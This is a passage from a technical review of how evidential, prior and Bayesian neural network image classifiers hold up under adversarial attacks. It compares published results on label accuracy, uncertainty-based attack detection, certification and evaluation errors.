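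The prior network looks like an exception, especially under FGSM, where its accuracy falls only from 52.3% to 46.8% between budgets of 1 and 4, a plateau similar to RS-NN's. Under PGD the plateau disappears, and accuracy at a budget of 4 is only 5.1%. Some of the prior network's advantage at smaller budgets could be real, but it needs to be tested with AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack before anyone relies on it.

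On MNIST, the evidential network kept 40.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 4, while none of the others kept more than 13%. This could again be gradient masking, because ReLU evidence can leave an attacker without a gradient. The study has no gradient-free attack on labels that could test this.

### Does more evidence still mean a correct answer?

The 2018 claim was mainly about uncertainty on errors, so low accuracy alone doesn't refute it. Kopetzki and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR) to test how well the total evidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. To compute it, one ranks all predictions from most to least certain and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct predictions found so far. A perfect ranking, with every correct prediction above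 every wrong one, scores 100.

On CIFAR-10 the evidential network's score fell from 97.9 without an attack to 10.2 at a budget of 0.5. It looks like a total collapse of the uncertainty estimate, but most of the drop has a simpler cause. A random ranking scores the same as the share of correct predictions, which is the accuracy, and the accuracy also collapsed. The worst possible ranking, with every wrong prediction on top, has a score that depends on accuracy too. If π is the share of correct predictions, that score is

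1 + ((1 − π) / π) · ln(1 − π)

The next table sets the evidential network's scores against both reference points.

| Budget | Evidential network's score | Random ranking (accuracy) | Fully reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 89.8 | 74.1 |
| 0.1 | 85.9 | 71.7 | 50.2 |
| 0.2 | 57.2 | 48.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Without an attack, the ranking achieves 79% of the possible improvement over chance. This share falls to 50% at an attack budget of 0.1 and 16% at 0.2. At 0.5, the score is slightly below chance. The evidential network then misclassifies nearly nine pictures in ten, and its evidence doesn't help a user find the ones it classifies correctly.

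At this budget, the other three networks also did worse than chance. The distilled network scored 18.1, a little below the 20.5 for a random ranking. The prior network scored 37.6, compared with 54.0 for a random ranking and 33.9 for a fully reversed one. The posterior network scored 7.8, compared with 13.2 for a random ranking and 6.9 for a reversed one. The prior and posterior networks were usually more certain when they were wrong, so accepting only their most certain predictions would have produced more errors than picking predictions at random.

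The prior network kept the most labels but had one of the most misleading uncertainty scores, which its accuracy alone would not have shown.

### Attacked pictures that look more certain than clean ones

A system could also use uncertainty to detect the attack itself, whether or not the label has changed. To test this, Kopetzki and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures and ranked them by uncertainty. AUC-PR is easier to interpret here because the shares are fixed. Chance is 50, and a score of about 31 means that every attacked picture is ranked as more certain than every clean one.

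| Network | PGD, 0.5 | PGD, 4 | FGSM, 0.5 | FGSM, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 46.3 | 42.5 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| Prior | 55.6 | 35.4 | 68.5 | 62.5 |
| Posterior | 42.1 | 31.2 | 65.7 | 73.8 |
| Distilled | 57.3 | 31.4 | 69.1 | 76.5 |

The posterior network's 31.2 is as low as the score can practically go. After a strong PGD attack, almost every attacked picture looked more certain than the clean ones. (The study gives identical CIFAR-10 figures under PGD for two different uncertainty scores, differential entropy and total evidence, so one of the two sets is probably a copy.)

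Under FGSM, all four networks were more uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones, as in the 2018 results, but under PGD at a budget of 4, all four were more certain about the attacked images. An FGSM test is therefore a misleading guide to how these networks respond to a competent attacker.

The loss that PGD raises suggests why. For a Dirichlet network, the cross-entropy is

−log p̂(true class) = log S − log α(true class)

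An attacker can at first raise the loss by removing evidence for the true class. With ten classes and no evidence, the loss reaches log 10, or 2.3. To raise it further, the attacker has to add evidence for wrong classes. With an evidence of 40 for one wrong class and none for the rest, the loss is log 50, or 3.9, and with an evidence of 1,000 it is 6.9. An attack with enough steps and budget therefore takes the network beyond having no evidence for any class and makes it confident in a wrong one, even though the attack wasn't designed to reduce uncertainty.

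Ledda and colleagues saw the same two stages in non-Dirichlet networks. Uncertainty rose while the attack was pushing an image across the boundary between classes, then fell steadily as the attack continued. An attacker who stops at the first wrong label leaves the image near the boundary, where its high uncertainty looks suspicious. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot move the image any further.

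The results are less bleak on MNIST's handwritten digits. Under PGD attacks with a budget of 1, the detection score was 75.9 for the evidential network and 96.7 for the prior network. However, every network still classified more than 89% of the digits correctly at that budget. At a budget of 4, the evidential network got most digits wrong, and its detection score was only 59.8.

Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that no Dirichlet network can detect PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 labels, whatever the uncertainty score. In their appendix, however, mutual information, which measures how much the probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet distribution disagree, gave the posterior network a detection score of 80.7 at an attack budget of 4. At a budget of 0.5 the detection score was only 50.0, so mutual information missed the smaller attacks that had already made the predicted labels unreliable. Still,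 the appendix shows that two uncertainty scores computed from the same output can respond to the same attack in opposite ways.

### Attacks on the score itself

In all the tests so far, the attacker wanted a wrong label, and any damage to the uncertainty score was a side effect. Kopetzki and colleagues also ran PGD attacks that targeted differential entropy, an uncertainty score that is highest for a flat Dirichlet distribution and falls as the distribution concentrates around one probability vector.

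They used it to tell familiar pictures (CIFAR-10) from unfamiliar ones (photographs of house numbers). One attack raised the entropy of the CIFAR-10 pictures so that they would look unfamiliar, and the other lowered the entropy of the house numbers so that they would look familiar.

At a budget of 0.5, attacks on the familiar pictures lowered the evidential network's AUC-PR from 80.3 to 21.7, and attacks on the unfamiliar ones lowered it to 34.6. Chance must be about 28 here rather than 50, because the two groups differ in size and the lowest scores in these results, 15.4, match the formula for a reversed ranking when 28% of the pictures are positives.

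The study also reports AUC-ROC, which is simpler to interpret. It is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so the chance level is always 50.

| Network | No attack | Familiar pictures attacked, 0.5 | Unfamiliar pictures attacked, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 88.0 | 24.6 | 47.9 |
| Prior | 62.4 | 13.8 | 14.8 |
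| Posterior | 87.0 | 30.2 | 33.5 |
| Distilled | 87.0 | 29.3 | 26.2 |

After an attack on the familiar CIFAR-10 images, the evidential network rated one of them as less familiar than an image of a house number about three times in four. It withstood attacks on the house-number images best, but even then its score separated the two kinds of image no better than chance.

Much smaller budgets also lower the evidential network's AUC-ROC. At 0.1, less than half a grey level per value if spread evenly, it fell to 69.1 for attacks on familiar pictures and 72.0 for attacks on unfamiliar ones.

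Ledda and colleagues later studied how best to make a network overconfident. They tested networks with dropout, ensembles of five networks, and DUQ, a method that measures uncertainty by a picture's distance from the nearest class centre. On CIFAR-10, with up to 150 steps of PGD and max-norm budgets of 1/255 to 8/255, they compared three targets for the attack on dropout and ensembles:

- lower the variance between the network's repeated predictions;
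- push the average prediction towards the likeliest wrong class;
- push it towards whichever class the network already favours.

The last of these, which they call the stabilising attack, generally worked best. It can use the whole perturbation budget to remove uncertainty because it doesn't have to move the image across a decision boundary. At 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance of the ensemble's predictions to around 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for a network trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues had not expected the ensemble to be the weakest method, because ensembles usually do well on clean data.

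They also simulated a system that declines to answer when uncertainty is high. It received 600 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 900 from CIFAR-100, and the networks had not learned the CIFAR-100 classes. Without an attack, the system rejected the unfamiliar pictures first. When those pictures were perturbed enough, it began rejecting familiar ones first, so declining to answer worsened its results.

Ledda and colleagues tested no Dirichlet network, but their point about DUQ applies to one. DUQ computes its label and its uncertainty from the same distances in a single pass, so an attack that moves an image's features close to a wrong class centre changes the label and lowers the uncertainty at once. An evidential network computes both from the same evidence values. Adding evidence for the top class, whether or not that class is correct, raises S and so reduces the uncertainty mass K/S, so the attacker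 doesn't need to defeat a separate detector.

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first attack on an uncertainty measure, which corrupts the scores without changing any labels. But they published it in 2021, after the first version of the study of Dirichlet networks. The 2024 paper also identifies only one earlier work on defences, which proposes two: training on examples that make the network's confidence as misleading as possible, and rescaling its confidence scores after training. However, Kopetzki and colleagues had already tried training on attacks against differential entropy in 2020.

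That training didn't help much. At a budget of 0.5, the evidential network's AUC-PR was 22.0 for attacks on familiar pictures and 30.3 for attacks on unfamiliar ones, close to the 21.7 and 34.6 without it. Training on label attacks raised the network's accuracy under PGD at that budget only from 11.5% to 14.6%. Adversarial training usually achieves far more, so the version used here was probably too weak to show how much it can help a Dirichlet network.

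### Certification with random noise

Every attack can miss adversarial examples, so Kopetzki and colleagues also looked for guarantees. They used randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier's decision with a majority vote over many copies of the picture, each with different Gaussian noise added. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies vote for the winner, then the vote can't change within a Euclidean distance of

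R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and 99% of the votes, R is 0.23. In practice the tester estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. The guarantee needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate it. It applies to the vote, though, and not to the original classifier.

Researchers normally certify class labels this way, but Kopetzki and colleagues certified the decision "familiar or unfamiliar". For each network, they chose the threshold on differential entropy that best separated the two groups in a validation set, then took a vote over the noisy copies. For networks without any special training, the table gives the percentage of pictures for which the vote was both correct and certified.

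| Network | Familiar, σ = 0.1 | Unfamiliar, σ = 0.1 | Familiar, σ = 0.5 | Unfamiliar, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 53.2 | 54.9 | 13.1 | 94.3 |
| Prior | 83.2 | 3.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Posterior | 23.6 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Distilled | 63.7 | 27.9 | 53.0 | 77.6 |

A perfect score in one column means little without the score in the other. At σ = 0.5, the prior network classified every picture as familiar and the posterior network classified every picture as unfamiliar. These decisions are extremely stable but useless, because they don't separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Noise tends to shift the uncertainty of all pictures in the same direction, so most of them end up on one side of the threshold, which creates a trade-off between the two kinds of certificate.

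The evidential network was the most balanced at σ = 0.1, but its results of 53.2% and 54.9% are hardly better than guessing. A further 43.0% of images, apparently from CIFAR-10, got a certificate for the *wrong* decision. Kopetzki and colleagues consider such images worse than adversarial examples because no small change would correct the mistake.

Part of this failure comes from the noise rather than from weakness to attack. These networks had not been trained on noisy pictures, and σ = 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. When Kopetzki and colleagues added noisy pictures to the training data, the evidential network's certified shares at σ = 0.1 rose to 58.9% for familiar pictures and 92.9% for unfamiliar ones. The posterior and distilled networks also improved overall, while the prior network switched from classifying nearly everything as familiar to classifying nearly everything as unfamiliar.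 Training on PGD attacks against the labels made the evidential network's results erratic, with certified shares of 29.4% for familiar and 96.6% for unfamiliar pictures at σ = 0.1, but 84.2% and 8.4% at σ = 0.2.

In the version published at ICML in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues report more success with median smoothing, which adds noise in the same way but takes the median of the resulting scores instead of a vote. They say it makes Dirichlet networks significantly more robust, whereas adversarial training has only a minor effect.

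If only the uncertainty decision is certified, an attacker can still change the label. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) certifies both for classifiers that decline to answer when their uncertainty is high. One of its guarantees is a distance within which the label stays the same and the uncertainty stays low enough for the classifier to answer.

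## Bayesian neural networks: the same claim under stronger tests

Bayesian neural networks are the usual alternative to evidential ones, and researchers have claimed that they too inherently resist adversarial attacks. For Bayesian networks, a mathematical argument supports the claim. Researchers have also re-tested it thoroughly and found mistakes that could recur in tests of belief-function networks.

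An ordinary network has one value for each weight. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over all its weights w. The designer chooses a starting distribution p(w), called the prior, and the training data D turn it into a posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

To classify a picture x, one draws n weight settings from the posterior and averages their predictions:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/n) Σ p(y | x, wᵢ)

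If the data are consistent with several answers, the sampled networks make different predictions and their average is uncertain. No one can compute the posterior of a deep network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples whose distribution approaches the true posterior as the sampler runs longer, but it is too slow for large networks. Variational inference takes less computation and fits a simpler distribution to the posterior.

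### Why the gradients might cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that averaging over the posterior leaves an attacker with no gradient to follow:

1. Natural pictures fill only a thin sheet, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A network that fits them perfectly has zero loss everywhere on the sheet, so an attacker has to leave it.
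2. The training data don't determine how the network behaves off the sheet. For any weight setting, there is another with the same outputs on the sheet and the opposite slope away from it.
3. If the posterior gives both settings equal weight, their slopes cancel, so the average of ∇ₓL(x, w) over the posterior is zero.

Each sampled network may be easy to fool on its own. The protection comes only from the average.

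This version assumes unlimited training data, a very large and fully trained network, a smooth data manifold, an uninformative prior and samples from the exact posterior. Step 3 also requires the two opposite kinds of setting to be equally common in the posterior. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and proves a version of it. The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions. It works for any amount of data but requires the data manifold to be a linear subspace. Real pictures don't form one, since averaging pictures of a 3 and an 8 usually doesn't produce a digit. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds.

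The effect does appear in a toy problem with data on a straight line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the average slope away from the line was 0.013 for one HMC network and 0.123 for an ordinary one.

Even where the theorem holds, adversarial examples may exist nearby, just as they may where RS-NN's gradients are zero. Bortolussi and colleagues' plots show non-zero slopes off the line, so an attack that starts from a random point within the budget could find a gradient to follow. The researchers say that their guarantee covers only gradient-based attacks.

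### The original experiments

Carbone and colleagues attacked Bayesian networks on 500 pictures with a max-norm budget of 0.1. They also tried a random attack that moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 without using a gradient. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset and inference method | Random | FGSM | PGD |
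|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as support for their theory because it suggests that the gradients had vanished. It is also a well-known sign of gradient masking. A random change that fools the network is an adversarial example, so the HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST was at most 85%, regardless of the accuracy measured under PGD.

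The 2022 paper reports more cautious figures. Under PGD at the same budget, an HMC network on MNIST scored 86.4%, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary network. The paper also tests ZOO, a gradient-free attack that estimates the gradient from repeated queries. ZOO did less damage to Bayesian networks than to ordinary ones. This is better evidence than gradient attacks alone, but the budgets differed between the types of network, and the ZOO score was the average change in predicted probability, not robust accuracy.

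### The re-test: predicting labels

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, re-examined the code behind these experiments and trained their own Bayesian versions of a four-layer convolutional network (CNN) and ResNet-18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used four inference methods: HMC, dropout, standard variational inference, and function-space variational inference, a newer method that works with the functions a network computes instead of its weights. HMC was feasible only for the CNN, which has about 100,000 parameters.

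PGD took 40 steps and used ten posterior samples at each step. The max-norm budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Inference method | MNIST CNN, clean | MNIST CNN, PGD | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, clean | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, FGSM | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26 | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| Dropout | 99.39 | 0.52 | 94.12 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
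| Variational | 99.21 | 0.64 | 94.75 | 37.17 | 5.25 |
| Function-space variational | 99.27 | 0.60 | 93.48 | 43.85 | 5.18 |
| None (ordinary network) | 99.34 | 1.10 | 93.46 | 23.95 | 4.74 |

On CIFAR-10, networks using function-space inference were nearly twice as robust as an ordinary network under FGSM, but the difference disappeared under PGD, much as it did for Dirichlet networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary CNN kept 8.02% accuracy under PGD, slightly more than any of the Bayesian CNNs.

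These budgets are large enough to break almost any undefended network, so they could hide a modest Bayesian advantage. Feng and colleagues therefore also tested smaller budgets. The results varied a lot with the random seed and training settings, but Bayesian networks had no marked advantage.

A defender of the theory could still object that the HMC run described in the appendix may have been too short to explore much of the posterior. It drew 100 samples, with 20 steps of size 0.001 for each. It reached about 96% clean accuracy, not the 99.26% in the table, so the description may not cover every HMC network in the study. Feng and colleagues show that networks people can train in practice don't get the protection the theorem describes, but they don't dispute the theorem itself.

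### The re-test: using the uncertainty

The other two tasks test whether uncertainty helps a system decide when to reject a picture. Half the pictures in each test set are clean, and the other half are either attacked pictures or pictures of unfamiliar things, such as house numbers for a CIFAR-10 network. Feng and colleagues call the unfamiliar case semantic shift, and any label the system gives those pictures counts as wrong. The system rejects the most uncertain pictures first, and its score is its accuracy on the remaining pictures, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

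Suppose half the pictures are clean, and a classifier labels all of those correctly and all the rest wrongly. Random rejection then scores 50. Feng and colleagues put the best and worst possible scores at 87.5 and 12.5, but they assume that accuracy changes linearly with the share of pictures rejected. If only wrongly labelled pictures are rejected, and they make up a share r of all pictures, accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r), so the limits are about 84.7 and 15.3.

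For attack detection, PGD and FGSM target only the label, while PGD+ adds 40 steps that lower the model's uncertainty. For semantic shift, PGD lowers the model's uncertainty about the unfamiliar pictures and does not alter the familiar ones.

| Dataset and inference method | Attack detection, FGSM | Attack detection, PGD | Attack detection, PGD+ | Semantic shift, no attack | Semantic shift, PGD |
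|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, function-space | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, variational | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

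When random noise replaced the attack in the second half of the set, the scores were about 99 or higher because the networks still classified nearly everything correctly. After PGD, most networks assigned lower uncertainty to the attacked pictures than to the clean ones, even though the attack hadn't targeted uncertainty. On semantic shift, the attacked CIFAR-10 networks scored near the minimum, meaning the system rejected almost every familiar picture before it rejected a picture of a house number.

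HMC is a partial exception. Its uncertainty detected attacks better than chance on MNIST, though on Fashion-MNIST its score under PGD+ was 41.3. A closer approximation to the posterior may therefore make the uncertainty harder to corrupt, at least in a small network, without making the predicted label more robust.

### The errors, and which could recur

Feng and colleagues examined four earlier studies with public code: the two on vanishing gradients, a 2018 study by Smith and Gal on detecting attacks with dropout, and a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues on a training penalty meant to make Bayesian networks robust. The last column below applies their findings to RS-NN and evidential networks, which make one prediction without sampling.

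| Error | Study | Possible without sampling? |
|---|---|---|
| A second softmax in the attack's loss | All four | Yes |
| Raw scores so large that gradients become zero | Carbone; Bortolussi | Yes |
| A PGD step size of 10,000 or more | Zhang | Yes |
| Batch normalisation in training mode during the test | Smith and Gal | Yes, if the network has such layers |
| Noisy comparison pictures clipped to the wrong pixel range | Smith and Gal | Yes |
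| An average of gradients in place of the gradient for the average prediction | Carbone; Bortolussi | No |
| An attack on one randomly sampled network | Zhang | No |

The double softmax arises because standard attack software applies a softmax to its input, which should be raw scores, whereas Bayesian networks usually output probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and each probability of 0 into 0.085. The loss then stays between 1.46 and 2.46 whatever the network predicts, which weakens the attack. Evidential networks and RS-NN also output probabilities, so running AutoAttack on them could introduce the same error. Giving the software the logarithms of the probabilities avoids this, because a softmax turns them back into the original probabilities. Manchingal and colleagues attacked RS-NN's own training loss, so there is no particular reason to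 suspect this error in their published figures.

Zero gradients are a more immediate concern for RS-NN. Feng and colleagues avoided them by dividing the raw scores by 100 while creating the adversarial images, much as Carlini and Wagner had done for defensive distillation.

The averaging error depends on sampling. Let pᵢ be the probability that sampled network i gives to the true class. The two gradients are

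for the average prediction: −Σ ∇pᵢ / Σ pᵢ

for the average loss: −(1/n) Σ (∇pᵢ / pᵢ)

The second divides by each pᵢ separately, which gives too much weight to networks that the attack has already fooled, where pᵢ is tiny. The attacker wastes effort on them while other networks still predict the correct label.

After these corrections, an HMC network of the type used by Carbone and colleagues scored 2.19% on MNIST under 40-step PGD, compared with the published 97.0%. The variational network scored 0.07%, compared with 93.8%. However, Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 here, while the original figures are for 0.1, and this difference may account for part of the drop.

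The correction mattered less for Zhang and colleagues' network, which fell from 3.64% to 0.04% at a budget of 0.3. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaging error in the code of a 2021 paper on certified Bayesian robustness. They estimate that fixing both errors would lower an HMC network's accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST from 40% to about 6%. In Smith and Gal's test on photographs of cats and dogs, detection was no better than chance.

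### Replies and later work

Neither Carbone's group nor Bortolussi's seems to have published a reply. The journal version of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper appeared online on 22 April 2024, a few days before Feng and colleagues posted theirs, so it can't be read as a reply. The weakness was not entirely new. Däubener, Frank and colleagues had already noted in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) that attackers succeeded against Bayesian networks by estimating the gradient from several posterior samples.

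In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) extended the attacks on uncertainty so that an attacker can steer the whole predictive distribution towards a chosen target. Against a small variational network trained on MNIST, perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 0.5 almost erased the difference in entropy between digits and unfamiliar letters. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters.

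One of their simpler experiments was more favorable to the Bayesian approach. They used linear regression with two inputs, where the exact posterior is available, and tried to quadruple the variance of a prediction. For a point among the training data, a perturbation of 1, equal to the inputs' standard deviation, wasn't enough. The attacker would have had to move the point well away from the data, where epistemic uncertainty should be higher. The variational image network did not provide this protection.

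Some researchers still rely on the older claim. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) describes dropout uncertainty as a reliable warning because it rises sharply when an attack lowers accuracy. Its results table gives the rise only as "Sharp rise", without a number.

Others now try to build robustness into the posterior. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the usual likelihood with one that accounts for attacks, and reports that this posterior is consistently more robust than the classical one. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also models the attacker during training, and its tests include a version of PGD+. Feng and colleagues had objected that Bayesian networks trained on attacked images in earlier work no longer approximated the posterior for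 the original data. The linear-regression paper avoids part of this objection by explicitly defining a different posterior, though its guarantees don't extend to deep networks.

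## Using uncertainty to flag attacked inputs

Ordinary Dirichlet networks don't reliably flag their errors under attack, because strong PGD attacks often make them more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Researchers have tried to fix this by training networks to be uncertain about attacked images, comparing their outputs on altered copies of an image, and adding separate detectors.

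The results depend heavily on whether the attacker accounts for the detector. An attacker who ignores it accepts any perturbation that changes the label, and may happen to trigger the detector. One who knows about it looks for a perturbation that changes the label while keeping the uncertainty low. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods with attacks designed to avoid detection, and found dropout uncertainty harder to evade than the rest. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, took that as a reason to try Dirichlet networks, which give similar measures of uncertainty without sampling.

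### The reverse KL loss

A prior network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which it computes as exponentials of its raw scores. It learns by matching a target distribution that the designer sets by hand. For a training picture of class c, the target is

αₖ = β + 1 if k = c, and αₖ = 1 for every other class

In Sensoy and colleagues' terms, β is the target evidence for the true class. Malinin and Gales set β to 100 for ordinary CIFAR images and to 0, which gives a flat distribution, for unfamiliar ones.

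Their earlier version, from 2018, minimised the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(target ‖ network). This loss heavily penalises giving little probability to any region where the target has high probability, which is a problem when classes overlap. Suppose the training set contains many similar blurry pictures, half labelled "cat" and half labelled "dog". Averaged over these pictures, the target has two peaks, one at certainty of a cat and one at certainty of a dog. A single Dirichlet distribution can cover both peaks only by spreading out, which requires low parameters. The network's output then wrongly marks such pictures as unfamiliar, even though they are common in the training set.

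The reverse divergence, KL(network ‖ target), avoids this. Its average over the same pictures is smallest when the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the averages of the targets' parameters. With ten classes and β = 100, the parameters are 51 for cat, 51 for dog and 1 for each of the other eight classes. They total 110, the same as for an unambiguous picture, and the distribution centres on an even split between cat and dog. The network can therefore distinguish strong evidence for both classes from a lack of evidence.

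On CIFAR-10, prior networks trained with the forward loss alone misclassified 14.7% of clean images. Those trained with the reverse loss misclassified 7.5%, slightly less than the 8.0% for a standard network.

How well a prior network detected unfamiliar pictures depended on which unfamiliar pictures it was trained on. One network was trained with CIFAR-100 as familiar data and TinyImageNet as unfamiliar data. Its AUC-ROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 pictures from CIFAR-100 ones was only 57.8, compared with 76.5 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks and 50 for chance. A network trained this way may not assign high uncertainty to pictures unlike its unfamiliar training examples, and the same could happen with attacks that were not in its training data.

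### Training a network to doubt attacked pictures

Malinin and Gales then replaced the unfamiliar pictures with attacked ones and set β = 1 for them. With ten classes, the targets are as follows.

| Training picture | β | Sum of parameters | Probability of the true class | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 110 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Attacked | 1 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Unfamiliar | 0 | 10 | No true class | 1 |

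The training target for an attacked picture is almost flat, with 0.18 for the true class and 0.09 for every other class. The network should therefore still choose the right label, but with low confidence, which signals that something is wrong. Standard adversarial training trains the network only to choose the right label.

At each training step, FGSM perturbed the images towards a randomly chosen wrong class, with a budget that varied from image to image. The perturbations were designed to produce a sharp Dirichlet distribution on that class, so the network trained on attacks meant to cause confident errors.

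The loss gave attacked pictures 30 times the weight of clean ones. When the perturbation is tiny, the two pictures are nearly identical but have very different targets, so the network learns a compromise weighted toward the attacked picture's target. By the averaging rule for the reverse loss, the compromise for the true class is (101 + 30 × 2) / 31, or about 5.2, so the evidence would be about 4 instead of 100. Malinin and Gales mention this interpolation as a natural result of the loss. It could also make the network less certain about clean pictures.

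They trained VGG16 networks this way on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared them with an ordinary network and one given standard adversarial training, each with and without dropout. The adversarial training used FGSM instead of PGD, which Mądry and colleagues recommend, so it was a weaker baseline than it could have been.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

The detector's score was mutual information, which depends on both the predicted probabilities and the total evidence. To evade it, Malinin and Gales used a version of PGD with momentum and a max-norm budget of 30 grey levels, nearly four times the usual 8. For example, if the clean prediction was 0.92 for cat and 0.03 for dog, the attack swapped the two probabilities and searched for an image that would produce the result. A successful attack changes the label but leaves the probabilities looking as natural as before.

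They measured the outcome with a joint success rate, which counts an attack only if it changes the label *and* escapes detection. The rate depends on the detector's threshold, so they chose the threshold at which it equals the share of clean pictures that the detector wrongly rejects. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 steps, the joint success rate was 0.25 against the prior network and 0.5 against every other network. A rate of 0.5 means that the detector does no better than tossing a coin. (Malinin and Gales call 0.5 the maximum, but an attack that made pictures look more certain than clean ones could exceed it.)

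The prior network clearly did better, but a rate of 0.25 isn't much protection. At that threshold, the system refuses a quarter of all clean pictures, and a quarter of the attacks succeed unnoticed. Refusing fewer clean pictures would let more attacks through. On CIFAR-100, the prior network's advantage over the other networks was smaller. Malinin and Gales claim only that a successful attack takes more computation, and their results support that.

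They attribute the advantage to the number of conditions an attacker must meet. To fool a detector based on softmax confidence, the attacker has to make one raw score high enough relative to the others. To fool a prior network, the attacker must also get the absolute level of the scores right, because raising or lowering them all together changes the total evidence. Training on attacked images then rules out some of the inputs that might have met both conditions.

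The extra conditions make the attacker's search harder but don't guarantee that it will fail. The attacker can adjust 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to control only ten network outputs. The attacker also doesn't have to reproduce a natural output exactly, but only has to change the label while keeping the uncertainty below the system's threshold for accepting an image.

The main attack also targeted only part of what the detector uses. Matching the swapped probabilities fixes the relative levels of the raw scores but leaves the total evidence free. Malinin and Gales tried a second attack that swapped the Dirichlet parameters, and it succeeded less often. They suggest this is because two sharp Dirichlet distributions at different corners barely overlap, which makes the divergence between them hard to minimise. If so, the difficulty comes from the attacker's choice of loss, and another loss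 might avoid it. An attacker could change the label first and then use the remaining steps to raise the total evidence, much as PGD+ lowers the uncertainty of Bayesian networks.

Attacks built using a second prior network, with the same design and data but different random starting weights, failed completely against the original on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is weak evidence that the method's good results are not due to gradient masking.

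Malinin and Gales say they evaluated only strong max-norm attacks. They left Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack, and another attack that limits the sum of the changes, for later work. Their appendix does include a Euclidean version of their own PGD attack, which was slightly more successful than the max-norm version.

### Disagreement between altered copies

*Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) proposes conflict-aware evidential deep learning (C-EDL), which avoids the computationally demanding step of retraining on attacked pictures. C-EDL makes five altered copies of each picture by rotating it up to 15 degrees, shifting it up to two pixels and adding slight noise, which should not change the label. A trained evidential network processes every copy, and C-EDL lowers the total evidence if the outputs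 conflict.

It measures two kinds of conflict. The first, C_intra, is the extent to which the evidence for a class varies between copies. For each class, one divides the standard deviation of αₖ over the copies by its mean, then averages the results over the classes. The second, C_inter, is high when a single copy gives similar support to several classes:

C_inter = average over copies of [ 1 − exp( −1.5 · Σ (2 · min² / (max · S))² ) ]

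The sum runs over all pairs of classes, min and max are the smaller and larger parameter of the pair, and S is the sum of all parameters. C-EDL combines the two measures and scales down the average parameters ᾱₖ:

C = C_inter + C_intra − C_inter · C_intra − ½ (C_inter − C_intra)²

α̃ₖ = ᾱₖ · exp(−C)

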